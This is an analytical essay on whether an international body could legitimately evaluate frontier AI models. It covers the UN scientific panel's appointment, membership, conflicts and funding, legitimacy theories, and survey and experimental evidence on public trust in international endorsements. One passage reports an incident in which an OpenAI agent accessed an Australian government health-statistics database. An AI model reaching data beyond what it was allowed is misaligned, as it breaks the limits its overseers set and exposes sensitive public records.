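At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive technology blocs that force countries to choose sides, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). China would probably see a testing body made up mostly of American allies as such a bloc. Fu also called for better regulation and emergency cooperation, but in Xinhua's account he did not offer to open Chinese models to foreign evaluators.

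The United States and China are more willing to deal with each other directly. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met on 24 September, their governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. After the summit, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026).

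A bilateral channel could be very useful in an emergency, and two governments can set one up much faster than 193 can negotiate a treaty. But each side decides what to tell the other, the channel gives neither a way to check what the other reports, and other countries may hear nothing.

### What could a body evaluate without them?

If the Call's supporters founded an institution with France, Japan and the United Kingdom, but without the United States or China, it could still do a good deal of testing.

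Open models, including the many that Chinese companies publish, would be the easiest to evaluate, because evaluators can download, retrain and retest them without asking the developer. Evaluators can also test closed American models as ordinary customers do.

To get deeper access to closed models, the institution could offer its staff to the European Commission as independent experts under the AI Act, but confidentiality rules would limit what those staff could tell other members. It could also ask Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for voluntary access, citing their promises in Paris, although the qualifications in the Declaration make it easy for them to decline.

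Incidents are another promising subject for an international team to study, because the victims hold evidence that the developer does not control. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia could give its records to an international team without OpenAI's permission. If other countries shared records of their own incidents, the team could compare the cases.

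The institution could also audit its members' regulators. Early audits in Canada, Japan and Kenya would test the method before anyone tried to apply it to a superpower. Members could require an independent evaluation before their hospitals or ministries bought an AI system, giving developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

The largest gap would be models that American and Chinese companies use internally but have not released. The institution could not inspect their training, read the companies' complete test records, or count the chips in their data centres without permission. It also could not verify an agreement between the two countries to slow AI development. In principle, its members could put pressure on both countries through the chip supply chain, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But this would be an enormous economic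 and political risk for the Netherlands, and it is hard to imagine the country taking it just to get inspectors into a laboratory.

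## What would make an international evaluator legitimate?

A new institution could test many models without the United States or China, but governments outside it would still have to decide whether to accept its findings. Most of them could not repeat the tests, so they would need a reason to rely on results they had not checked. Theories of legitimacy try to explain what could count as such a reason.

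### Three accounts of legitimacy

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) propose a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They reject the view that an international body is legitimate simply because states agreed to create it. Many states violate their own citizens' rights, so their agreement carries little moral weight, and requiring every state to agree would give dictatorships a veto. They also think it unrealistic to demand that the body be as democratic as a state, since there is no worldwide electorate to hold it to account.

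Under their standard, an international body normally needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but this is not enough. They add these criteria:

- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The body must not persist in violating basic human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence.
- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide something people could not get without it, and no feasible alternative should do the job much better.
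- *Integrity.* Its conduct must roughly match its stated procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq failed badly here. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the most serious charge was that UN overseers had ignored their own procedures.

A body has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. It can be legitimate without being perfectly just, in which case critics should try to reform it rather than reject it.

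Outsiders can rarely judge any of this directly, because insiders know much more. Buchanan and Keohane therefore rely heavily on transparency. Outsiders find it hard to learn whether an institution breaks its own rules, but fairly easy to notice that it refuses to answer questions about them. Buchanan and Keohane compare such an institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. Publishing documents is only a start, because journalists, researchers and campaigners also need to be able to interpret them and challenge the institution's goals.

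Their account concerns bodies that make rules and penalise those who break them. It applies better to an agency that could cut off a country's chip imports than to the Panel, which nobody has to obey. They also warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it could do a job nobody else is doing. A critic who called the Panel illegitimate for not testing models would make a similar mistake, because states never gave it that task.

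*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) draws a different distinction, between input and output legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy when they reflect, through participation, what the people concerned want, and output legitimacy when they solve problems those people share. An AI evaluator would gain input legitimacy by giving people who depend on AI systems a say in what it tests, and output legitimacy by finding dangerous abilities before they cause harm. Scharpf was writing about national democracies and the European Union. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that at the national level, success on one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for failure on the other. It also argues that a policy needs stronger justification the more it threatens people's important interests. This seems right for AI bodies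 too, so an evaluator that could keep a model off the market would need much stronger justification than one that only publishes reports.

The third account is about scientific advice. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues found that efforts to apply science are more likely to succeed when the information is salient, credible and legitimate all at once. *From regional climate models to usable information* explains the three terms. Information is salient if it is relevant to decision-makers, credible if it meets accepted scientific standards, and legitimate if the process that produced it was unbiased and considered different people's interests. "Legitimate" here roughly means fair, a narrower sense than Buchanan and Keohane's.

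A technically excellent test of whether a model can break into company networks might still be of little use to a Kenyan regulator worried about mobile-money fraud. If the developer chose all the tasks, the regulator might also suspect that the result was unfair, even if every score was correct.

### When the criteria conflict

A working paper by Cash and colleagues examines trade-offs between the three qualities in cases such as El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. For an AI evaluator, the most obvious trade-off is between wide representation and speed.

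Suppose an evaluator must approve a finding within a week, before the developer releases the model, and each member independently has a 95% chance of replying in time. If every member must reply, an evaluator with five members meets the deadline 77% of the time (0.95^5), while one with 40 members meets it only 13% of the time (0.95^40). The larger body would get credit for fairness because of its wide membership, but it would publish most of its findings after the release.

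But the delay comes mainly from the rule that everyone must reply. If the 40-member body needed replies from only 30 members, it would almost always meet the deadline. Scharpf similarly argues that governments become less able to act as more participants gain a veto. The Panel avoided the worst of this problem by deciding that one member's rejection could not stop publication.

Dropping unanimity could make decisions less representative. The ten members who miss the deadline may be those with the heaviest teaching loads and the fewest assistants, and they may come mostly from poorer countries. A well-resourced majority would then make the decisions, even though the membership as a whole was representative. Requiring the 30 replies to include every region would help, but it would bring back some of the delay.

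Public comment takes time too. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting a procedure from national administrative law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites objections before it decides. An evaluator with only a week for each model could not do this every time. But it could consult the public on its test methods in advance, publish a provisional verdict on time, and revise it after hearing objections.

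Representation and expertise don't always conflict. The Panel's example of a dangerous medical mistranslation into Tigrinya shows that a wider range of members can make a report more accurate as well as fairer.

### The vote to appoint the Panel

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members cast no recorded vote. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

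The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, gave several reasons for its opposition:

- The Panel and the Dialogue were "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition.
- Authoritarian governments might influence international bodies and use them to promote surveillance.
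- The UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

It preferred to work with "like-minded nations" that share its values.

Supporters replied mostly by explaining why the Panel was needed. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can manage alone. Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's demand that developing countries have a fair part in governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office had independently reviewed the candidates for the Panel.

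The charge that the Panel overreaches is weak, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and is not allowed even to recommend policies. The worry that it will overreach in the future is more reasonable, because the Assembly could widen its mandate by another vote that the United States would lose. The worry about authoritarian influence is also partly fair. No government can veto the Panel's text, but a member who lives under an authoritarian government may find it dangerous to contradict that government, even though the rules say members serve in a personal capacity.

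The complaint about selection seems the strongest. Guterres's answer identified the reviewers but did not explain why these 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others. The Assembly also voted on the list as a whole, so governments could not reject individual candidates. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank.

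The American vote does not make the Panel illegitimate by Buchanan and Keohane's standard. They expect a few democracies to stay outside any given institution, and most other democracies that voted supported the Panel. They also want consent to be ongoing, and suggest that states might reaffirm it from time to time. The Assembly's coming review of the Global Digital Compact gives governments a chance to reaffirm theirs.

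Supporters of the Panel also set conditions. The European Union called the Panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy". The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. The co-chairs described much of this to governments in June but did not explain what they meant by a "sufficient majority".

### The Panel's members and their employers

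Nearly half of the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are women, and all five of the UN's regional groups have seats. Going by the nationalities in the Panel's July report, eight members come from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, while the Network has one African member and none from Latin America. The Western group, counting the United States, is still heavily overrepresented on the Panel, with 15 of the 40 seats but only about 15% of the UN's member states. This probably reflects where AI experts have trained and worked.

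Nationality is only a rough guide to a member's outlook, and the July report does not list employers. Silvio Savarese, for example, is listed under Italy but has been chief scientist at Salesforce, a Californian software company that sells AI agents. Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind is listed under France. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded the cloud-computing business of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

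Including people who have worked at AI companies is defensible because they know how those companies make decisions about testing and what they tend to leave out of published reports. Excluding them all would make the Panel look more impartial but might make its findings less accurate. The resolution allows at most two members per affiliation, which prevents any one company from holding more than 5% of the seats but does not limit the industry's total share.

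At the June briefing, the EU asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa answered that members keep their disclosures up to date and that the Panel limits access to its meetings and documents. She added that when someone is concerned about undue influence, members are "very transparent about it among the panel".

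That is a good internal rule, but outsiders cannot see whether it works. If the Panel discusses OpenAI and one of its members works for a competitor, readers should be able to find out whether that member took part. Members also promise, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. This promise guards against orders better than against self-interest, since an employee knows without being told which findings would embarrass the company.

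### The secretariat and the donors

Bengio told governments in June that the Panel is independent of every company, government and institution, "even the UN itself", but it depends on the UN for nearly all its support. The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, under Amandeep Singh Gill, an under-secretary-general. The same office helped review the candidates and has staff who handle the Panel's fundraising. Nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN system, including UNESCO and the UN's human rights office.

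The arrangement is practical, because part-time experts could hardly have organised so many meetings alone, and the staff who helped draft the text answered to the Panel. But the UN has an interest in what the Panel finds. When the report describes a UN platform as a promising option, a sceptical reader could reasonably ask whether the secretariat influenced the wording. The Panel could answer by publishing the comments UN staff made on its drafts.

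The report thanks four donors for money or help in kind: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group founded by eBay's creator, Pierre Omidyar. It says the Panel could not have done its work without them. Naming the donors is better than hiding them, but the list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether one donor paid for most of the work.

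Spain had also helped to negotiate the resolution that created the Panel, and hosted its first in-person meeting. In 2015, Omidyar Network invested in Rappler, the Philippine news site that Ressa co-founded, and in 2018 it gave its stake to the site's managers. None of this shows that a donor changed a finding, but it is better for readers to learn of such links from the Panel than from a critic.

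Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its decisions affect. The Panel's donors have less power than the bank's because they don't vote on its reports. However, Bengio used part of the June briefing to ask governments for more money, and a body that must keep raising funds has a reason to avoid offending potential donors.

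### The case for a universal body

The Panel grew out of a recommendation by the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI (Minkara, 2026). The advisory body looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them, while only seven took part in all of them.

The best argument for including the 118 is that evaluation involves choices that technical skill cannot settle, such as which dangers to test for first, which languages to test in, and how much risk to accept. A group of rich countries might reasonably put cyberattacks on banks first, while a poorer country might care more about a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice in a local language. Both priorities are legitimate, but without the 118, only the rich countries would choose between them.

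Scharpf describes the underlying problem in economic policy. A German decision on interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for those who made it. AI creates the same problem, since a model that officials in London or Washington consider safe enough may be in use in Nairobi the next day. Elections do not solve this, because they make governments answer only to their own voters. A body open to all states gives the governments of other affected countries at least a formal place to object.

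Universality cannot mean a seat for everyone, however. The Panel's members come from 37 countries, which leaves 156 UN members without a national on it. Its claim to be universal rests on the Assembly, where every state could vote on the appointments and can question the co-chairs. But the Assembly represents governments, and some of them silence the citizens who would have the most to say about AI.

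### The case for a small group

The few governments that can test a frontier model have staff who know how to draw out its full abilities, security that developers trust, and working relationships with the companies. Adding many members that lack these would not produce more tests, and each could leak secrets. A developer may also give evaluators access only days before release.

On this view, a small group serves outsiders better than a slow universal body, because a timely warning about a dangerous model helps a country whether or not it had a vote. Buchanan and Keohane also include comparative benefit among their criteria for legitimacy, and a body that cannot do its job loses much of its claim to support, however fairly it chooses its members.

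Scharpf recommends something similar for the EU. When members cannot all agree, he would let smaller groups adopt common solutions that apply only to themselves. An AI testing group could follow this rule if it tested models and published the results without telling other countries what to do. The group would be harder to justify if it also restricted those countries' access to chips or models.

The UK AI Security Institute's early access to American models, including Mythos, has let it produce evidence that the Panel cannot. But it is part of a government department, and British ministers decide what it works on. They created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 they renamed it and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They were entitled to do this, and British voters who disapprove can vote them out, but a Nigerian who thinks that bias in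 AI systems is a serious danger has no comparable way to object.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, proposes judging such cases by whether the people affected by a decision can in practice challenge, review and override it. The British institute would do well on this test for people in Britain and poorly for almost everyone else. The Panel would do a little better internationally because every government can question its co-chairs, but even governments cannot make it reconsider a finding.

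The case for a universal body is strongest in choosing what to test, setting acceptable levels of risk and hearing complaints, where wide participation matters most, while the case for a small group is strongest in running the tests, where skill and speed matter most. A representative body could therefore approve a test programme once a year and leave a few capable institutes to carry it out. Developers would still have to grant access, and the institutes would have to accept priorities from countries that contribute little money or expertise. Britain might well reject those priorities, but its reasons would at least be public.

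### Features that outsiders can check

Rules that outsiders can check for are more useful evidence of legitimacy than claims of independence and fairness, because almost any institution will make those claims.

| Feature | What to look for | The Panel so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict rules | A public register of employers, income and funding, and a record of who withdrew from which discussion | Members must keep disclosing their interests, but the July report lists only their countries |
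| Published dissent | How many members rejected each important finding, and why | A member can have a rejection of the whole report recorded; nobody did in July |
| Appeal | A deadline for complaints, and reviewers who did not write the finding | The founding resolution provides none |
| Correction | A dated public list of errors and changes | It has promised updates to its report and briefs |
| Stable funding | The amount from each donor, a limit on any one donor's share, and commitments for several years | It names its donors but not what each gave |

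Appeals will matter more once an international body runs its own tests. In the 2024 pilot, a fault in one team's setup lowered a model's mathematics score by more than six percentage points. A developer should be able to appeal such a result. So should a hospital or government that thinks a favourable result is wrong, because a system open only to developers would correct only the errors that hurt them. An appeal should not delay publication, or companies would appeal whenever they wanted more time.

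In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. When an Indian government study challenged claims about the glaciers' rapid retreat, the IPCC's chair dismissed it as "voodoo science", and the IPCC admitted the error only in January 2010. After an outside review, it adopted a procedure for handling errors and a policy on conflicts of interest in 2011. The AI Panel could adopt both before it needs them. The inconsistent figures on new jobs in its July report would be an easy first case, because anyone can check whether the Panel corrects them in a later version and discloses the change.

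Funding is harder to secure. Compulsory contributions from all UN members would make the Panel less dependent on a few donors, but states often pay late. At the meeting that appointed the Panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their debts below the level at which a member can lose its vote. The Panel would also have to compete for money with peacekeeping and aid, and a large contributor that disliked its findings could try to cut the Panel's budget. A mixture of sources would be safer, with no donor giving more than about a quarter of the total and enough in reserve to pay for the next annual report if the largest donor withdrew.

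## Does endorsement by an international body change public opinion?

Most people will hear only that a UN body has called an AI system safe or dangerous, and will decide whether to believe it without looking up the body's rules on appeals or conflicts of interest. Political scientists have tested how such statements affect public opinion, at first mostly on war and later on health, climate and other subjects. An international body's approval often increases support for a policy, but mainly among people who already value the body or have no firm view of the issue. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of an international body's verdict on an AI system, so any conclusion about AI drawn from these studies is an inference.

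### Surveys on who should regulate AI

Three recent surveys give some idea of what the public already thinks about AI regulation. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers trust in particular regulators. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), led by University of Melbourne researchers, covers the kinds of regulation people want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between hypothetical proposals.

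| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | January–June 2025; 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus two US surveys | Whether people trust the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively | Median across countries: EU 53%, US 37%, China 27% |
| KPMG | November 2024–January 2025; over 48,000 people in 47 countries | "I think AI systems should be regulated by...", followed by five options to agree or disagree with | 76% agreed with international law and regulation, the most popular option |
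| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025; 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US | Which of two proposals people prefer | International proposals did slightly better than national ones |

People could agree with as many options as they liked, and 65% also wanted regulation by the industry that uses or develops AI, so the 76% is a weaker mandate for international regulation than it looks. When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between proposals, those with international regulation won roughly 51 or 52 times in 100, about 3 percentage points more often than those with national regulation. The preference for safety over innovation was about four times as large. Most people seem happy for international bodies to have a role, but this rarely decides which policy they prefer.

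Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK favoured international regulation of AI, while those in China preferred national regulation and those in the US had no clear preference. Public demand for an international evaluator would therefore be weakest in China and the US, which have most of the frontier developers. Support for international regulation was strongest for AI in warfare, which the UN Panel is not allowed to study.

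Pew Research Center asked people whether they trusted governments and the EU to regulate AI, but didn't ask about the UN. Its *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 55% trust their own country to do so, ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Politics explains part of the variation. In the United States in 2025, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, according to IT-Online.

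Broader research on international organisations offers a rough guide to attitudes towards the UN. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) finds no long-term worldwide decline in how legitimate citizens consider these organisations. *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025), a review of the field, describes a study by Koru and Mutz that surveyed the same Americans five times over several years. Overall support for four international organisations remained stable, but the gap between the parties grew.

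All three AI surveys ended before the General Assembly appointed the Panel. Their questions were also about regulating AI, which is a different job from assessing it.

### Trust in a body and belief in its findings

Surveys of general confidence in the UN don't measure whether people trust its assessments of AI. A person can distrust the UN and still believe what 40 scientists say about AI agents, or admire its work with refugees but think it knows nothing about software.

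People also distinguish between the two kinds of trust when they discuss AI labels, which tell buyers that a product has met some standard. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant said that trusting AI in general was different from trusting a label's statement about a model's performance. Another wondered whether anyone could rely on a label about something so specific. A UN verdict on a frontier model would be at least as specific as a label, so people who trust the UN might not trust its verdict.

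General attitudes probably matter most when people know nothing else about a body. Koru and Mutz found that Americans' opinions rarely differ from one international organisation to another. They also described fictitious organisations to people and varied whether each was national or international. Republicans perceived the international ones as more liberal, whatever the organisations did. The Panel is less than a year old, and many Americans will presumably react to its connection to the UN before they learn who its members are. Their opinion of the UN is therefore a fair guide to their first reaction, but a poorer one to what they would think after reading a particular finding.

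### A second opinion

A president who wants a war has a reason to exaggerate the case for it. An international institution without that reason can offer the public a second opinion. Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, tested this idea on Americans using a hypothetical US intervention in East Timor, and also analysed survey data. Endorsement by an institution increased support for using force among people who valued that institution and among people who had no confidence in the president.

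This pattern makes sense if endorsements work by giving information, because a second opinion is useful mainly to people who doubt the president and respect the institution. An AI developer that calls its own product safe is in a similar position to the president. If the finding from the war experiment carries over, an international verdict should have the most effect on people who value the body and distrust the developer. The comparison is imperfect because most people have some idea of what a war involves, but few could say what it means for a model to fall below a threshold for self-improvement.

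Researchers including Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz have found that the Security Council's authorisation increases public support for military action. The effect of an endorsement also depends on what people expect the body to say. Chapman (2009), in *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, explains the Council's influence on public support through the audience's beliefs about the Council. Approval is more informative when it comes from a body that people expected to object. Similarly, someone who expects Russia to oppose almost any American plan learns little from a Russian veto. In experiments by Matsumura and Tago, the effect on support seemed to depend on which permanent member was likely to veto the action.

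People would expect approval from an AI evaluator known for approving almost everything. If unexpected judgements also affect public opinion more when they concern AI, that evaluator's rare objections would have more effect than its approvals.

### A signal of what other countries accept

An endorsement can also persuade people who have no opinion of the body's expertise, because they take it as a sign that other countries are likely to cooperate. *Effect of international organizations' direct engagement with the public* (Kim, Woo and Yang, 2026) cites Wallace's finding that UN approval increases support for humanitarian interventions because people expect the UN to help coordinate countries. It also cites Mikulaschek's finding that Americans support a military intervention more when the Security Council approves it unanimously than when some members do not approve.

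Unanimity could matter for AI too, though this is again inferred from findings about war. The Panel could have told the public in July that none of its 40 members had rejected the report. That is easier to understand than "broad consensus", though people might wrongly take it to mean that every member agreed with every finding.

Experiments on climate policy show that joining an international agreement can also change public opinion. In *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, Tingley (2019) presented Americans with scenarios in which the United States had or had not joined the Paris climate agreement. Support for policies to control emissions was much higher when the country had joined, even though countries set their own targets under the agreement and are not bound by them. A country's own promise is different from a verdict by an outside body, but both give people a standard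 for judging what their government does next.

Such a standard can do harm if it is too low. In the climate experiments, a modest pledge made modest policies look acceptable and reduced support for stronger ones. An overambitious pledge also backfired, because people thought less of ambitious policies that fell short of it. The first result suggests that an AI body that endorsed an undemanding safety test could make a company that barely passed it look responsible.

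### A cue that people read through their politics

The same endorsement can attract some people and put off others. Johnson and Rickard told some Americans that Agenda 21, a plan for sustainable development, came from the UN. This increased overall support for the plan but made conservatives less likely to think it was important.

The experiment closest to AI regulation concerned large technology companies. In July 2021, Chapman and Li (*Can IOs influence attitudes about regulating "Big Tech"?*, 2023) gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a message about the dangers posed by these firms, then asked whether they supported more regulation. They varied the message's source and whether it stressed human rights or monopoly power. International sources had the largest effect on people who favoured international cooperation and on people on the political left. This difference in emphasis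 had little effect. Chapman and Li conclude that polarisation may limit what international organisations can achieve on this subject.

Republicans might therefore discount a UN warning about frontier AI more than Democrats would. This inference requires less extrapolation than one from studies of war, since both cases concern American technology companies. But Chapman and Li measured support for a policy, whereas an evaluator mainly wants people to believe a factual finding. AI may also be less partisan than some other subjects, at least for now. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people's attitude to international cooperation affected which kind of AI regulation they preferred, but their left-right ideology did not.

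A body's leadership can also serve as a political cue. Arias and Hulvey (2024), in *China's Leadership of IOs*, found in an experiment in Brazil and France that Chinese leadership of the UN made the organisation seem less legitimate. US leadership did too, though Dellmuth and Tallberg describe that effect as weaker. People thus seem to object to control by great powers in general. The Panel's limit of two members per nationality could reassure people who know about it.

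### Expertise or a familiar name?

In two experiments on the American public, endorsement by the UN affected support for a policy more than did endorsement by organisations known for their technical expertise or by prominent campaign groups (Greenhill, 2020, *How can international organizations shape public opinion?*). One experiment concerned REDD+, an international scheme to reduce deforestation, and the other concerned the resettlement of Syrian refugees.

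A likely reason is that people have heard of the UN, while a body's expertise cannot persuade people who don't recognise its name. If this applies to AI, a verdict from the UN might persuade Americans more than one from the Network, even though the Network has more first-hand evidence because its member institutes test models.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is both famous and expert, and some experiments with it measure belief in facts, which makes them more relevant to AI evaluation in one respect. In April 2022, Kim and colleagues showed 2,865 American adults four statements correcting common misconceptions about COVID-19. They told one group that the statements came from public health officials, and three other groups that they came from the WHO. One of the WHO groups also read that the organisation employs more than 8,000 leading experts, and another read that critics accuse it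 of deferring to China. Everyone then rated the trustworthiness of the guidance on a four-point scale.

The ratings were nearly the same in all four groups, with no statistically significant difference between the WHO and domestic officials. Even the accusation about China had no clear effect, perhaps because many people had already heard it. But political independents trusted the guidance more when it came from the WHO, especially if they had read about its experts. Democrats and Republicans mostly had firm opinions already. Before the experiment, Democrats' trust in public health agencies averaged 2.54 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.77 for independents and 1.67 for Republicans.

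Kim and colleagues had predicted that independents would respond most, so the result is more credible than if they had noticed the pattern afterwards. But it comes from only part of the sample, and someone should repeat it before anyone bases a communication strategy on it. Overall, the experiment shows only that the WHO and American officials were about equally persuasive. It does not show that naming the WHO had no effect, because no group saw the statements without a source.

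Other experiments on WHO endorsement had similar results. Matsumura and colleagues found that WHO endorsement made people more willing to take a vaccine, but no more than endorsement by other credible organisations did. Heinzel and Liese found that WHO endorsement increased support for COVID-19 measures only among people who rated the WHO's expertise very highly.

If these health results carry over to AI, Americans and Britons may trust a UN verdict about as much as one from their own government's institute. UN verdicts would then matter most in countries that have no such institute, or where people distrust their government. An experiment in Pakistan gives some evidence that UN approval matters outside rich countries. Anjum and colleagues found that people there were more likely to support policies to improve women's rights when they learned that the UN had proposed them.

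### Does criticism have more effect than approval?

Researchers have studied criticism *by* international bodies and criticism *of* them, and the two are easy to confuse.

Criticism by an international body can change public opinion. In studies that Dellmuth and Tallberg review, UN criticism reduced American support for drone strikes. It also worsened opinions of Russia across 49 countries after Russia annexed Ukrainian territory, especially where the news media covered the UN's resolution heavily. But these studies do not compare the UN's criticism with its approval of the same policy, so they cannot show which has the stronger effect.

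Criticism sometimes backfires too. People support an investigation by the International Criminal Court less when it concerns their own country, and sanctions can make them rally around their government. Public shaming by international organisations seems less likely to provoke such a reaction than shaming by campaign groups. A UN finding against OpenAI might still annoy some Americans who would accept the same finding about a Chinese company. This is an inference from disputes over war crimes and human rights, where national loyalty is probably much stronger than loyalty to a software company.

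The best-known evidence that criticism is stronger than praise concerns statements *about* international bodies. In January 2015, Dellmuth and Tallberg asked nearly 10,000 people in Germany, the UK and the US to rate their confidence in organisations such as the UN and the World Trade Organization from 0 to 10. Most first read a short statement praising or criticising the organisation, which came from a national government, civil society groups or the organisation itself.

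Praise raised average confidence by 0.24 points and criticism lowered it by 0.28. Praise from civil society groups raised it by 0.36, but an organisation's praise of itself had no clear effect. It made no difference whether a statement concerned how democratic the organisation was or how well it solved problems.

Dellmuth and Tallberg have thin evidence for their conclusion that criticism has more effect than praise. The two effects differ by only about 0.04 points on an eleven-point scale. Their significance test compares people who read criticism with people who read praise, so it shows that the two moved opinion in opposite directions, but not that one had a larger effect. For statements by governments and civil society groups, praise had the larger effect. The safer reading is that criticism and praise both have small effects of similar size.

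The experiment also suggests that political attacks on an AI evaluator would mainly persuade supporters of the government making them. The only clear drop in confidence after government criticism was among people who identified with a governing party. President Trump's remark about a "globalist scheme" therefore probably reduced confidence in UN work on AI mostly among his own supporters, many of whom may already have had little confidence in it.

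An international body can benefit from defending itself when attacked. Ghassim's *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* reports a worldwide experiment in which organisations' statements in their own favour did not raise support by themselves, but generally cancelled out attacks by governments and protesters. A press release about the Panel's independence would therefore do little good when nobody is attacking it, but the same facts might help after a public attack.

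### Seals and labels on AI products

The experiments that do involve AI products test certification seals that companies could print on a product, and their results are mixed. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust, but that trust in the AI system increased among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

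That second result resembles the one Grieco and colleagues found for war, but it concerns AI directly. It does not establish that trust in the institution caused the increase, because people who trust certifiers may be more trusting in general. Wischnewski and colleagues also found that participants most wanted verification of the AI system, although they understood verification seals the least. A UN seal could easily be misunderstood too. Someone who saw it on a chatbot might assume that the UN had checked the chatbot's medical advice, when it had tested only whether the underlying model could help with cyberattacks.

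One explanation for the mixed results is that a label adds nothing once an AI system already seems trustworthy enough. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes earlier research on this "trust tipping point". If so, a UN endorsement might do more for an unfamiliar developer than for a company whose products people already use every day.

These studies do not establish how people would respond to an international evaluator. A seal certifies that a product is good enough to use, whereas a body like the Panel deals with risks that may fall mainly on people other than the customer. For example, a customer may be happy with an accurate chatbot even if the developer cannot control its AI agents.

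### From the experiment to the public

Nearly all of this evidence is limited because the researchers made sure people saw the message, and in ordinary life most people would not. *The first image reversed* (Bearce and Cook, 2018) argues that many people lack the attention and knowledge to process signals from international organisations, and that some who do pay attention dislike these organisations and do not interpret the signals as intended. In the KPMG study, 83% of people were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Presumably even fewer follow the work of a new UN panel.

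If reading an endorsement raises belief in a claim by 5 percentage points, and one adult in ten hears about it, average belief among all adults rises by only half a point. News coverage can shrink the effect further. Chaudoin found that an international body's statement has less influence when articles feature its opponents prominently, and the American government would probably give reporters plenty of opposing quotations.

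Changing what people do may be even harder than changing their opinions. Chang and colleagues ran experiments with over 22 million Facebook users in five countries and found that appeals to an international organisation's legitimacy had little effect on whether people donated to it.

Public opinion can still matter when few people are paying attention. Sommerer and Tallberg found in an experiment that politicians take public opinion into account when deciding how much authority and money to give international organisations. Ministers may also read the Panel's reports even if voters do not. But ministers have advisers and must consider national interests, so results from ordinary citizens are a weak guide to how governments would respond.

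### The missing experiment

An experiment on AI evaluation could start with a claim that developers make, such as "our new model does not give people without scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon". Researchers would randomly assign participants to seven groups. One group would read only the claim. Each of the other six would also read that an outside evaluator had tested the model and either agreed or disagreed. The evaluator would be a UN testing body, the participant's own government or an independent nonprofit.

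All participants would then estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the claim is true. Separate questions would ask whether they would use the model and whether the company should release it, because people may believe a finding and still oppose the policy that seems to follow from it. Researchers should measure trust in the UN, the government and the developer at least a week earlier, so that the trust questions do not influence the other answers.

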